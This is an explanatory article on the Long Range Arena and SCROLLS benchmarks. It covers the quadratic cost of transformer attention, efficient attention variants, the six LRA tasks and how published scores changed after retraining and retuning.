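# The Long Range Arena and SCROLLS benchmarks and what they measure about transformers on long inputs

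## Why long inputs are hard for transformers and how they were tested before 2020

Long Range Arena (LRA) and SCROLLS are two benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for machine-learning models that process long inputs. In *Long Range Arena* (2020), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues had small models classify sequences of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 characters, symbols or pixels. *SCROLLS* (2022), by researchers at Tel Aviv University, the Allen Institute for AI, IBM and Meta, consists of language tasks on documents that are naturally long, often thousands of words. Both address a problem with the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer can relate any two parts of its input directly, but the computation this takes grows with the square of the input's length. By the summer of 2020, researchers were proposing more efficient variants at a rate of almost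 two a month but had no agreed way to tell which ones worked.

### Attention and what it costs

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, usually words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A token can also be a single byte, which makes the sequence for the same text several times longer, or a single pixel of an image whose rows are joined end to end into one sequence.

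Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translating sentences. Its central operation is attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over other positions. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The layer divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, because very large scores would make training stall. A function called softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

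Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original model had eight heads per attention layer. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

Attention is appealing for long inputs because it links the first element to the last in one step. A recurrent network, the main alternative in 2017, reads one element at a time and carries a running summary forward, so information from the first element has to pass through n steps to reach the last. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make it easier to learn long-range dependencies, where the right output depends on parts of the input that are far apart.

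Long inputs are hard for transformers because attention computes a matrix, QKᵀ, with one score for every pair of positions. An input of 1,024 positions gives about 1.05 million scores per head and layer. An input of 16,384 positions, sixteen times as long, gives about 268 million, or 256 times as many. This hardly matters for single sentences, because attention needs less computation than recurrence when the sequence has fewer positions than the model's vectors have entries (512 in the original transformer). A report or a book chapter is much longer than that. *Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) calculated that the score matrix for a single input of 64,000 tokens would fill 16 gigabytes. It added that a program can keep memory proportional to length by computing one query's scores at a time and recomputing them as needed during training, instead of storing the whole matrix. The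 number of multiplications still grows with the square of the length.

Attention also accounts for only part of a transformer's computation. *Efficient Transformers*, a survey by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), attributes roughly half of it to the feed-forward layers, whose computation grows only in proportion to input length. Measurements in the LRA paper reflect this mixture of linear and quadratic growth. When Tay and colleagues lengthened the input from 1,000 to 4,000 elements, an ordinary transformer slowed from 8.1 to 1.4 steps per second, a factor of nearly six. Purely quadratic growth would have slowed it by a factor of sixteen. Peak memory on each chip rose elevenfold, from 0.85 to 9.48 gigabytes.

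Plain attention also ignores the order of tokens, because it computes a weighted average. Shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. A transformer therefore needs a positional encoding, which adds information about where each token is. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a pattern of sines and cosines computed from its position, and found that learned position vectors did about equally well. Later schemes such as rotary encoding represent the distance between two positions instead. The choice matters a good deal for images read as a single line of pixels, because the model has no other way to determine that pixel 33 sits directly below pixel 1 in a picture 32 pixels wide.

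### Cheaper forms of attention

An efficient transformer is a variant whose attention costs less than the square of the input length. The benchmarks compare several families of them.

The simplest approach uses local windows, in which each position attends only to its neighbours. Vaswani and colleagues had listed this idea as future work. Information from further away has to travel up through the layers, so the receptive field, meaning the stretch of input that can influence one position, grows with depth. With 22 layers and windows of 256 tokens, it reaches back a little over 5,000 tokens.

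Fixed sparse patterns add some distant connections that the designer chooses in advance. The Sparse Transformer combines a local window with attention at regular intervals, so its total attention computation grows as about n√n for an input of n tokens. Longformer and BigBird add a few global tokens, which attend to every position and receive attention from every position.

With learned attention patterns, the content of the input determines which tokens attend to each other. The largest scores dominate a softmax, so Kitaev and colleagues reasoned that each query needs only the keys most similar to it. Their Reformer uses a hash function that tends to put similar vectors into the same bucket, sorts the sequence by bucket, and computes attention only within short chunks of the sorted sequence. This reduces the computation to about n log n for a sequence of length n. The Sinkhorn Transformer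 learns to sort blocks of the input so that related blocks end up side by side.

Low-rank methods rely on the score matrix containing much less information than its size suggests. Linformer uses a learned projection to reduce the n keys and values to a much smaller number k, which leaves n × k scores to compute. Nyströmformer approximates the full matrix from a sample of it.

Kernel methods, such as the Performer and the Linear Transformer, replace the softmax with a product of separately transformed queries and keys. The program can then multiply the keys with the values first, which gives a small matrix whose size does not depend on n, and apply the queries afterwards without ever computing the n × n matrix.

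Low computational complexity in theory does not guarantee speed, as Tay and colleagues warn in their survey. In the LRA measurements on inputs of 4,000 elements, the Reformer ran at 1.1 steps per second, slower than the ordinary transformer's 1.4, while the Performer reached 8.0.

Each shortcut also brings an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that exists before the model processes any data. A local window favours patterns among nearby elements, while a low-rank method favours attention patterns that compress well. An ordinary transformer has fewer such preferences, which may help or hurt depending on the task and the amount of training data. A useful comparison of efficient transformers would show which biases suit which tasks.

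### Why the early tests settled little

In 2020, a reader could not tell whether hashing worked better than low-rank projection, because developers had not tested these methods on a common task. The *SCROLLS* paper describes the evaluation of that period as something of a "Wild West". Kitaev and colleagues tested the Reformer on a copying task, 64,000-character stretches of Wikipedia text and image generation. *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues, 2021) lists other cases: the Performer's developers used books and protein sequences, Linformer's used a collection of mostly short documents joined end to end, and Longformer's used question answering and summarisation.

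Training also differed. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from labelled examples of the task. Most language models are instead pretrained to predict hidden or upcoming tokens in a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned, which means trained more briefly on the task itself. Pretraining improves results so much that it can hide the effect of the architecture, which is one reason Tay and colleagues give for excluding it from LRA.

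Comparisons are also difficult because some attention methods can reuse pretrained weights more easily than others. Longformer started from the weights of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on shorter texts. Local attention can reuse such weights because it computes the same scores as ordinary attention, only fewer of them. The Performer and Nyströmformer compute attention differently, and Xiong and colleagues found that starting variants of this kind from RoBERTa put them at a significant disadvantage. A good score for Longformer might therefore reflect how well its attention handles long text, or merely how well it reuses RoBERTa's weights.

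### What perplexity rewards

One measure did recur across papers, and that was perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity takes the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, averages their negative logarithms and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave equal probability to 33 candidates, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 33. The best models scored about that on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers* (2020) introduced a learned-pattern model that sorts tokens into clusters, and reports a perplexity of 33.2 for it, against 33.6 for an earlier model.

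Such a gain does not necessarily show better long-range ability, because it is averaged over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to guess from their neighbours. For example, Tay and colleagues note that a model will very likely predict "e" after the letters "appl", whatever the previous chapter was about.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured the effect in an LSTM, a type of recurrent model. They removed all but the most recent part of the trained model's context. Perplexity was only 1 per cent worse with the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 of Wikipedia text, than with the full context. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with unrelated text did, so the model apparently retained little about those words beyond their rough topic.

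Like recurrent networks, a transformer built for long inputs can make little use of distant text. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which had reached a perplexity of 33.2 on PG-19. The model accepts 8,192 tokens, but its perplexity stopped improving once it had about 2,000. Shuffling the text beyond that point lowered perplexity slightly. Longer context helped with some tokens. For infrequent ones, about 9 per cent of the sample, perplexity fell from roughly 1,200 to 1,180 as the context grew from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, then rose again. For words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, perplexity kept falling up to the full length, which suggests that the model was copying them.

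In the most telling comparison, Sun and colleagues tested the full model against a version with local attention in place of the clustering heads. The full model was better by about the same margin regardless of context length, so much of its advantage came from making better predictions from nearby text.

These findings describe particular models, and the plateau at 2,000 tokens is not a general property of language. Even in the Routing Transformer, it depended on the text. Sun and colleagues found that perplexity kept improving up to about 5,000 tokens for fiction and for books written as one continuous work. Perplexity is still an average over all tokens, however, so it can hide failures on the few that depend on distant context. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for tokens that a reference model predicted well from a full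 government report of about 32,000 tokens, but to which it gave less than about a seventh of that probability when it had only the nearest 4,096. Only 1.42 per cent of tokens qualified. If a model failed on exactly these tokens, losing the minimum that the definition requires on each, its perplexity would rise by only about 3 per cent, and slightly better predictions of local grammar could easily offset that.

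*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which models' perplexity on long texts did not track their performance on long-context tasks. It also describes LongPPL, a variant that computes perplexity only over the tokens that depend on distant context and agrees much better with task results.

The tendency to rely on nearby text also affects training, since most language models learn by predicting the next token. Many recent models combine full-attention layers with local or recurrent layers. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of this kind and found that the full-attention layers provided nearly all of the ability to use distant text. Those layers developed this ability later when the local windows were 2,048 tokens wide than when they were 128, probably because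 a wide window already contains most of the information needed to predict the next token.

### Three meanings of "long-context"

Part of the confusion before LRA arose because one label covered three separate questions. The first is how much time and memory a model needs to process a long input, which researchers can measure even if the input is random noise.

The second is whether a model can learn a distant dependency when the task can't be solved without it. The Reformer paper tested this with a copying task. Each input is a string of 511 symbols repeated once, with a marker before each copy, so every symbol in the second half depends on the one 512 places earlier. A single layer of full attention solved the task perfectly. A single layer of hashed attention reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with four rounds of hashing but 77.9 per cent with one, because a single round sometimes puts matching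 symbols into different buckets. A single layer of attention limited to a narrow local window could not solve it. The task isolates the ability to use a distant dependency and requires no knowledge of language.

The third question is whether a model can understand a long document, which means finding the relevant passages, connecting them and drawing the right conclusion. This takes knowledge of language and the world, which in practice comes from pretraining. A long document does not necessarily test long-range ability, because the answer to a question about a 50-page report may be in one paragraph.

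LRA addresses the first two questions, with models trained from scratch. SCROLLS addresses the third and leaves entrants free to pretrain however they like.

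## The six tasks of Long Range Arena and how they were built

Ten researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind built LRA, with Yi Tay and Mostafa Dehghani as joint first authors. They had six aims. Every efficient transformer should be able to attempt every task. The setup should be simple, the inputs long, and the tasks hard enough to leave room for progress. The tasks should test different abilities, and all of them should be possible to run without an industrial computing budget.

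LRA has no translation, summarisation or next-token prediction tasks because some efficient transformers, including Linformer, cannot generate text one token at a time. In every LRA task, the model instead processes a whole input and assigns it one label from a fixed set. Its score is the percentage of inputs it labels correctly.

For simplicity, LRA excludes pretraining and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Pretraining is also expensive, so leaving it out lets more research groups take part. The models are small, with six layers and roughly 20 million adjustable weights for ListOps and film reviews, and four layers and about one million weights for citation matching. Training can also be short. The citation models train for 5,000 steps on 32 pairs at a time, a little more than one pass through the training data.

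It is hard to build a long-input benchmark that needs little computation, because long documents take a lot of computation to process and are hard to learn from without pretraining. Tay and colleagues mostly solved this by cutting ordinary data into very small pieces, and they describe processing text as bytes as a way to simulate a longer input. A film review of a few hundred words becomes more than a thousand bytes, and a tiny photograph becomes 1,024 pixels, so a long sequence in LRA does not necessarily contain much information.

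| Task | Input | Length | Classes | Chance score | Intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ListOps | Nested arithmetic | Up to 2,000 symbols | 10 | About 10% | Following nested structure |
| Text | Film review | Up to 4,000 bytes | 2 | 50% | Building words and phrases from characters |
| Retrieval | Two research papers | 4,000 bytes each | 2 | 50% | Compressing a document into one vector |
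| Image | Greyscale photograph | 1,024 pixels | 10 | 10% | Recovering a picture's layout from a line of pixels |
| Pathfinder | Drawing of dashed curves | 1,024 pixels | 2 | 50% | Tracing a path across an image |
| Path-X | Larger drawing of dashed curves | 16,384 pixels | 2 | 50% | Tracing a path over a much longer sequence |

### Long ListOps

Long ListOps consists of nested arithmetic on single digits. Every expression starts with an operator, followed by a list of digits and further expressions. MAX, MIN and MEDIAN return the largest, smallest and middle value of a list, and SUM_MOD returns the last digit of its sum. Tay and colleagues give a short example:

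[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]

The solution works from the inside out:

1. The smaller of 2 and 3 is 2, which leaves [MAX 4 3 2 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]].
2. In ascending order, the last list is 1, 2, 5, 8, 9. Its middle value is 5, which leaves [MAX 4 3 2 1 0 5].
3. The largest remaining value is 5, so the answer is 5.

If the final 2 were a 9, the median would be 8 and so would the answer. A digit at the end of the sequence can thus change the result of an operator at the start. The example has 17 symbols if each opening bracket and its operator count as one, while expressions in the actual task have up to 2,000. (The LRA paper's list of operators has MEAN in place of MIN, apparently by mistake, since the example uses MIN.)

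The task comes from *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018), which was designed to test whether models could learn to parse without being shown correct parse trees. Some language models of the time already tried to do this with sentences, grouping the words into a tree of phrases. They did well at judging how sentences relate in meaning, but their trees matched no recognisable grammar. Either the models could not learn to parse or the tasks they were tested on did not require it. Tests on ordinary language could not distinguish these explanations, because a sentence often has several valid parses and a model can do well without finding any of them.

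Each ListOps expression has a single correct structure, and a model that finds it needs only simple arithmetic. Nangia and Bowman chose simple operators to test parsing rather than calculation. They also adjusted the data to widen the gap between two kinds of recurrent network, the ordinary LSTM and the TreeLSTM. An LSTM processes the expression from left to right and has to remember a partial result for every operator whose bracket is still open, so its memory load grows with the depth of nesting. A TreeLSTM that receives the correct tree can deal with one list at a time. In their tests, a TreeLSTM with vectors of 128 numbers reached 98.7 per cent accuracy, while an LSTM with vectors of 1,024 reached 74.4. The two models that had to discover the trees themselves did worse than the LSTM, at 64.8 and 61.0.

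A year later, *Ordered Memory* (2019) introduced a model designed to learn tree structure. The model reached 99.9 per cent on the original ListOps and recovered the trees perfectly. Tay and colleagues made the task difficult again by using the same procedure to generate much longer expressions. The LRA version has 96,000 expressions for training and 2,000 each for validation and testing, according to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey of recurrent models and their benchmarks.

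A model may therefore fail Long ListOps because it cannot keep track of nesting, which was a problem even for short expressions, or because the relevant symbols are too far apart. The score alone does not separate these causes. MAX over a long list tends towards 9 and MIN towards 0, so the ten answers may not be equally common, and the chance score is only approximate.

### Film reviews and research papers as bytes

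In the Text task, the model classifies film reviews from the website IMDb as positive or negative. The 50,000 reviews are split equally between positive and negative, and between training and testing. Many earlier models had classified the same reviews word by word, but in LRA the model receives one character at a time and has to learn which combinations form words and which words form meaningful phrases.

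Processing the reviews as characters instead of words makes the task much harder, for reasons that have little to do with distance. Tay and colleagues note that models without pretraining reach accuracies in the high 80s with words but only the mid-60s with characters. An early remark and a later one that qualifies it are equally far apart in the text in both cases, so most of the lost accuracy must come from the extra work of assembling characters into words, from the longer sequence, or from both.

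The reviews are also shorter than the figure of 4,000 bytes suggests. According to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, the average review has 231 words. That is about 1,300 bytes at five or six characters per word, including spaces, so about two thirds of a 4,000-byte input would be padding (filler that brings every input to the same length). Tay and colleagues also trained each model at maximum lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 bytes and reported the best of the four results. A published Text score may therefore come from a model that processed at most the first 1,000 bytes of each review.

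In the Retrieval task, the model receives the text of two papers from the ACL Anthology Network, a collection of research on computational linguistics, and decides whether a citation links them. The task follows a setup that *Beyond 512 Tokens* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. Each paper is paired with every paper in the collection that it cites. For each of these positive pairs, there is a negative pair with a randomly chosen, irrelevant paper, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. In their version, Yang and colleagues deleted the reference lists, which would have given the answers away, and also the abstracts, to make the task harder. LRA uses its own split of the data, with 147,086 training pairs.

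An LRA model never processes the two papers together. The same encoder turns each paper into a single vector, and a small two-layer network (MLP) then computes a score from the two vectors X₁ and X₂, their element-by-element product and their difference:

score = MLP([X₁, X₂, X₁ × X₂, X₁ − X₂])

Tay and colleagues ruled out attention between the papers to test how well a model can compress a long text into a form useful for matching. The two papers total 8,000 bytes, but no attention connection can span more than 4,000.

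In the version of the dataset that Yang and colleagues used, papers averaged about 3,270 words, or nearly 20,000 characters. If the LRA texts are similar in length, 4,000 bytes covers about a fifth of the average paper.

A short excerpt may be enough for this task. Yang and colleagues found that a pretrained model with only 256 tokens from each paper classified 83.6 per cent of pairs correctly. Their best model, which used up to 1,536 tokens from each, reached 85.4 per cent. Pretraining mattered more than the additional text, since the same architecture scored only about 77 per cent when they trained it from scratch. A few paragraphs usually show what a paper is about, and two papers on the same narrow topic are more likely to cite each other than two random ones. A model can therefore do well by summarising each paper's topic and may seldom need to connect distant passages.

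### Photographs as a line of pixels

The Image task uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Tay and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale and joined the 32 rows of 32 pixels end to end. In this sequence, each pixel's position is:

position = 32 × (row − 1) + column

For example, the pixel in row 10, column 5 is at position 293. The pixel to its right is at position 294, but the one directly below it is at position 325, 32 places later. The three-by-three patch around it, the sort of area in which a model might detect a corner or an edge, covers positions 260 to 262, 292 to 294 and 324 to 326, so its nine pixels are spread over a stretch of 67 positions. Conversely, positions 32 and 33 are next to each other in the sequence but on opposite sides of the picture.

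Flattening an image creates long distances between parts that were close together. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, avoids this because its filters cover small square patches. LRA's rules forbid such filters at the input because the benchmark is meant to compare models that process sequences of separate symbols.

The model also starts with no information about how shades relate to each other, because LRA treats each of the 256 shades as a separate symbol, like a word in a vocabulary. At first, shade 127 is no more similar to shade 128 than to pure white. Tay and colleagues found that a trained transformer tended to give similar shades similar vectors, though the order was imperfect. The vectors for positions also reflected closeness in the picture, more clearly vertically than horizontally.

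According to the survey, there are 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The model has to learn about shades, layout and objects from those 45,000 labelled images alone, so a low score can have several causes besides weak long-range ability.

### Pathfinder and Path-X

Pathfinder images show white dashed curves on a black background, with two small circles. The model has to decide whether one of the curves connects the circles. The puzzle comes from research on human vision, particularly curve-tracing experiments that the psychologists R. Houtkamp and P. R. Roelfsema published in 2010. Linsley, Kim and colleagues at Brown University turned it into a test for neural networks in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (2018).

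The images were designed to prevent shortcuts. Every image contains two main curves of equal length and several shorter distractors. In a positive image, the circles mark both ends of the same main curve. In a negative image, each main curve has one circle. If negative images had contained only loose fragments, a network could have identified them by finding a circle with no long curve attached. Because every image has two full curves, the arrangement of dashes is the same in both cases.

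The distance between the circles could also have revealed the answer, because two unrelated curves may lie far apart. To prevent this, the drawing program places an invisible circle and a random line through its centre. The main curves start at the two points where the line crosses the circle, so they begin fairly close together. The program then adds one dash to each curve in turn. It picks each new angle at random, with small turns more likely so that the curves bend smoothly, and rejects any dash that would touch another. The program includes enough distractors, each a third as long as a main curve, to bring the total to 150 dashes.

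Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million images each, with main curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. One-layer convolutional networks did no better than chance on the two longer lengths. Deeper networks did better, but of three residual networks (a very deep type of convolutional network), only the one with 152 layers solved all three sets. A small one-layer recurrent network that repeatedly exchanged information between neighbouring parts of the image also solved all three. It needed four rounds of exchange for 6-dash curves, six for 9-dash curves and eight for 14-dash curves. People likewise need more time to answer accurately when the ends of a curve are further apart.

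These results suggest that a network can solve Pathfinder through many short steps, each linking one dash to the next. Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) reached a compatible conclusion in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, which compared Pathfinder with a puzzle made of cluttered letters. The letters required some knowledge of whole objects, while Pathfinder depended on low-level visual cues, such as whether nearby dashes line up. Connections between neighbouring positions helped networks group the dashes. Although the answer to a Pathfinder image depends on distant parts of it, a network does not necessarily need a single operation that connects those parts directly.

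For LRA, Tay and colleagues produced new images using Linsley's software and advice. The standard images are 32 × 32 pixels, much smaller than the original 150 × 150, but a model receives each one as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, so it has to learn the two-dimensional layout as well as trace the curve. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* lists 160,000 images for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing.

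Path-X poses the same puzzle with images of 128 × 128 pixels, which gives 16,384 positions. Vertical neighbours are now 128 positions apart, and a patch of three by three pixels spans 259 positions. Tay and colleagues included it to find out whether a model that succeeds at 1,024 pixels would fail at sixteen times that length. They trained models on Path-X directly and also tested models already trained on the smaller version. Neither approach produced a score above chance in 2020.

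Even the Path-X images have fewer pixels than the 22,500 in Linsley and colleagues' originals, which several image networks had handled almost perfectly two years earlier. Path-X was so hard because a general sequence model had to learn the task from scratch on flattened images.

### Required attention span

Tay and colleagues wanted a numerical check that their tasks involve long distances, so they defined a measure called "required attention span". It is the average distance between a position and the positions it attends to, weighted by how much attention each one receives. If position i gives position j the attention weight aᵢⱼ, then

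span(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × |i − j|

Suppose position 500 gives a weight of 0.7 to position 499, 0.2 to position 400 and 0.1 to position 100. The distances are 1, 100 and 400, so the span is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 60.7. To get a figure for a whole task, Tay and colleagues took their best ordinary transformer for that task and averaged its spans over all attention modules and 1,000 random validation examples. They found rather high values for all the LRA tasks and concluded that a model needs to do more than combine local information.

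The name "required attention span" is misleading because the metric is calculated from where one trained model directs its attention, which can differ from what the task requires. In the toy example, 70 per cent of the attention goes to the immediate neighbour, and two distant positions account for nearly all of the span. If the model would give the same answer without those two, the required distance is 1, but the measured span is still 60.7.

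Unfocused attention also produces a high value. A model that spreads its attention evenly over n positions has an average span of about n/3, even if it has learned nothing about which positions matter. That is roughly 341 for a sequence of 1,024 pixels and 1,333 for a review of 4,000 bytes. Flattening an image inflates the span too. A pixel that attends only to the pixels directly above and below it has a span of 32 in Pathfinder and 128 in Path-X, though these pixels are its immediate neighbours in the picture.

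The attention pattern on Long ListOps also comes from a transformer that usually got the answer wrong, with an accuracy of only about 36 per cent.

In a footnote, Tay and colleagues concede part of this. They describe the measure as mainly an indication, useful for comparing tasks with a reasonably strong model, and add that "a better model might only need to attend to shorter ranges". Their caution is supported by research they cite, in which limiting the range of attention improved a language model. They do not discuss in the footnote whether the same model might do just as well without its distant attention. The direct way to test that is to block attention beyond a certain distance, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses.

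### Rules for fair comparison

LRA also came with rules for researchers who wanted to compare a new model with the published scores. They had to keep the model's size unchanged, do no pretraining and keep the basic setup of each task. In particular, they could not switch from characters to words or add information about the layout of an image.

Each of these changes could easily affect scores more than a better attention method would. Processing film reviews as words instead of characters raises accuracy by around 20 percentage points. When Tay and colleagues gave an ordinary transformer a positional encoding based on rows and columns, its accuracy on the Image task rose from 42 to 62 per cent. The scores of all the models in their main comparison were within about six points of each other.

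Tay and colleagues give more specific instructions in the project's code repository. A new model may have at most 10 per cent more parameters than the standard transformer, and researchers may not change the number of layers or the size of the vectors. Researchers may choose their own settings if they rerun the competing models themselves instead of using the published scores for comparison. The aim was to stop people from comparing a carefully tuned new model with older ones that had not been carefully tuned.

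Fixed settings that suit one architecture may handicap another. Tay and colleagues acknowledged that a perfectly fair comparison was almost impossible and that thorough tuning might change the ranking. They had not prioritized finding the best settings, and they invited others to submit better ones, including for the existing models. They presented their scores as a starting point for further research.

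Researchers did not use the official leaderboard to track progress. The repository lists only two outside entries, and its owners archived it on 18 February 2025, but *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* lists more than a dozen papers with LRA results by 2024. It also notes that some recent work processes the CIFAR-10 pictures in colour, which gives a model information that LRA's greyscale version leaves out. LRA scores from different papers may therefore come from different model sizes, training procedures or even inputs.

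## The first Long Range Arena results and a check against real documents

Tay and colleagues published LRA with scores for eleven models: the ordinary transformer, a baseline limited to local attention, and nine efficient variants. Eight of the variants use methods outlined earlier, and the ninth, the Synthesizer, produces attention weights without comparing queries with keys. Only BigBird had a higher average score than the ordinary transformer, at 55.01 per cent against 54.39.

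| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Synthesizer | 36.99 | 61.68 | 54.67 | 41.61 | 69.45 | 52.88 |
| Performer | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
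| Sinkhorn Transformer | 33.67 | 61.20 | 53.83 | 41.23 | 67.45 | 51.39 |
| Linformer | 35.70 | 53.94 | 52.27 | 38.56 | 76.34 | 51.36 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.07 | 63.58 | 59.59 | 44.24 | 71.71 | 51.24 |
| Reformer | 37.27 | 56.10 | 53.40 | 38.07 | 68.50 | 50.67 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
| Local attention | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |

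Tay and colleagues left Path-X out of the average because no model scored above chance on it, so including it would not have affected the ranking. They concluded that no single design suited every purpose. BigBird came first overall without winning any task, and the other five tasks had four different winners.

### ListOps and the overall ranking

The models' scores differed most on ListOps, where seven models scored between 33.67 and 37.27 per cent and the other four between 15.82 and 18.01. Two of those four, the Performer and the Linear Transformer, are kernel methods, and Tay and colleagues suggested that such methods may be less effective on nested data.

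Later results make this explanation doubtful. Chen (2021), in *PermuteFormer*, found that a rule based on the first symbol alone is right 37.25 per cent of the time. The rule is to answer 0 if the expression starts with MIN, 9 if it starts with MAX and 4 otherwise. That matches the best model of 2020, so a model can score 37 per cent without handling nested structure. It also means that a short range can't explain the local-attention baseline's score of 15.82 per cent, since even the narrowest window at the start of the sequence includes the first symbol.

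The same architectures have also changed groups from one study to the next. In *Nyströmformer* (2021), which reran part of the benchmark with new code and smaller models, the Reformer fell from the top score of 37.27 to 19.05. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao, Fu and colleagues obtained 36.8 for the Performer, 38.8 for the Linear Transformer and 36.1 for local attention, all previously in the lower group. Whether a model scores near 17 or 37 per cent seems to depend more on the training run than on the type of attention.

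This one task was enough to decide the ranking. If the Performer's 18.01 on ListOps were replaced with Dao and colleagues' 36.8, its 2020 average would rise to 55.2 and overtake BigBird's. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which shares its two lead authors with LRA, points out the problem and recalculates the ranking for different selections of tasks. Without Pathfinder, the ordinary transformer comes first. Without ListOps, the Sparse Transformer leads, followed by the Performer and BigBird, and their averages differ by only 0.03 points.

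Researchers nevertheless relied on differences almost as small. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) reported that the Performer had the highest LRA score of all "scalable" transformers, defined as those that process more than 100 examples per second. The closest competitor in that group was the Sinkhorn Transformer, with a published average of 51.39 against the Performer's 51.41. But the five Sinkhorn scores in the table average 51.48. Either the published average or one of the scores is a misprint, so the Performer's lead may not exist.

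### Undertraining, overfitting and missing spatial information

On Retrieval, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the 2020 scores ranged from 52 to 60 per cent. Tay and colleagues observed that models with fixed sparse patterns did well and that low-rank and kernel models did worse. In the *Nyströmformer* rerun, all five models scored between 78.6 and 79.6 per cent, and the ordinary transformer scored 22 points higher than in 2020. Xiong and colleagues attribute such gains to longer training, and call LRA's limit on training steps arbitrary. The 2020 models saw each pair of papers little more than once during training, so their scores mainly reflect how quickly they started to learn.

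The Image scores range only from 38.07 to 44.24 per cent. Tay and colleagues give one score per model and do not estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Chen ran each model five times and found standard deviations on this task of 1.4 points for the ordinary transformer and 1.7 for the Performer. The standard deviation across the eleven models in 2020 was 1.8 points, so most of the differences in the Image column could be due to chance.

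A comparison of training and test accuracy in LRA's appendix is more informative. The ordinary transformer classified 69.45 per cent of its training images correctly but only 42.44 per cent of the test images. The Linformer reached 97.23 per cent in training and 38.56 in testing, and the Synthesizer 97.31 and 41.61. The models overfitted, learning details of particular pictures that did not help with new ones. Tay and colleagues tried many standard remedies on every model, but a large gap remained. The models could evidently use the 1,024-pixel input to tell the training images apart, but they were not biased towards the kinds of patterns that recur across pictures.

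Tay and colleagues showed how much such a preference helps by replacing the transformer's embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each shade of grey, with a small convolution over patches of three by three pixels. Test accuracy rose from 42.44 to 75.32 per cent, and a purely convolutional network reached 89.21. The convolution both groups pixels that are neighbours in the picture and treats brightness as a quantity instead of 256 unrelated symbols. Row and column positions alone, as mentioned earlier, raised accuracy to about 62 per cent, so the layout accounts for a good part of the gain but probably not all of it. Either change made several times as much difference as the choice of attention method, but both break LRA's rules.

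Path-X is harder to interpret, because a score at chance doesn't show what went wrong. Since the models averaged 72 per cent on the smaller Pathfinder images, Tay and colleagues took the failure as evidence that extreme length can prevent a model from learning anything. The state space model S4 solved the task a year later. Dao and colleagues then got an ordinary transformer to 61.4 per cent by training it first on images of 64 × 64 pixels and stretching its position vectors over the larger grid. So a transformer with full attention over 16,384 pixels can learn something about the task if its training starts with an easier version.

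### Scores after retuning

Tay and colleagues' warning that tuning might change the ranking proved justified. Dao and colleagues found that, after tuning, almost all attention methods reached similar accuracy on all five tasks. Their averages run from 54.9 for the Linformer to 59.6 for the Linear Transformer, with the ordinary transformer at 59.3 and local attention at 56.0. (They favoured the older methods slightly. Where they could not reproduce a published score, they used the better of two earlier ones.)

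The Performer's average score varied widely between papers, although the basic method stayed the same. It was 51.41 in the original paper, 53.63 in *Nyströmformer*, 58.00 in *The Devil in Linear Transformer* (2022) and 58.9 in Dao and colleagues' rerun. The 7.5-point range is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models in 2020.

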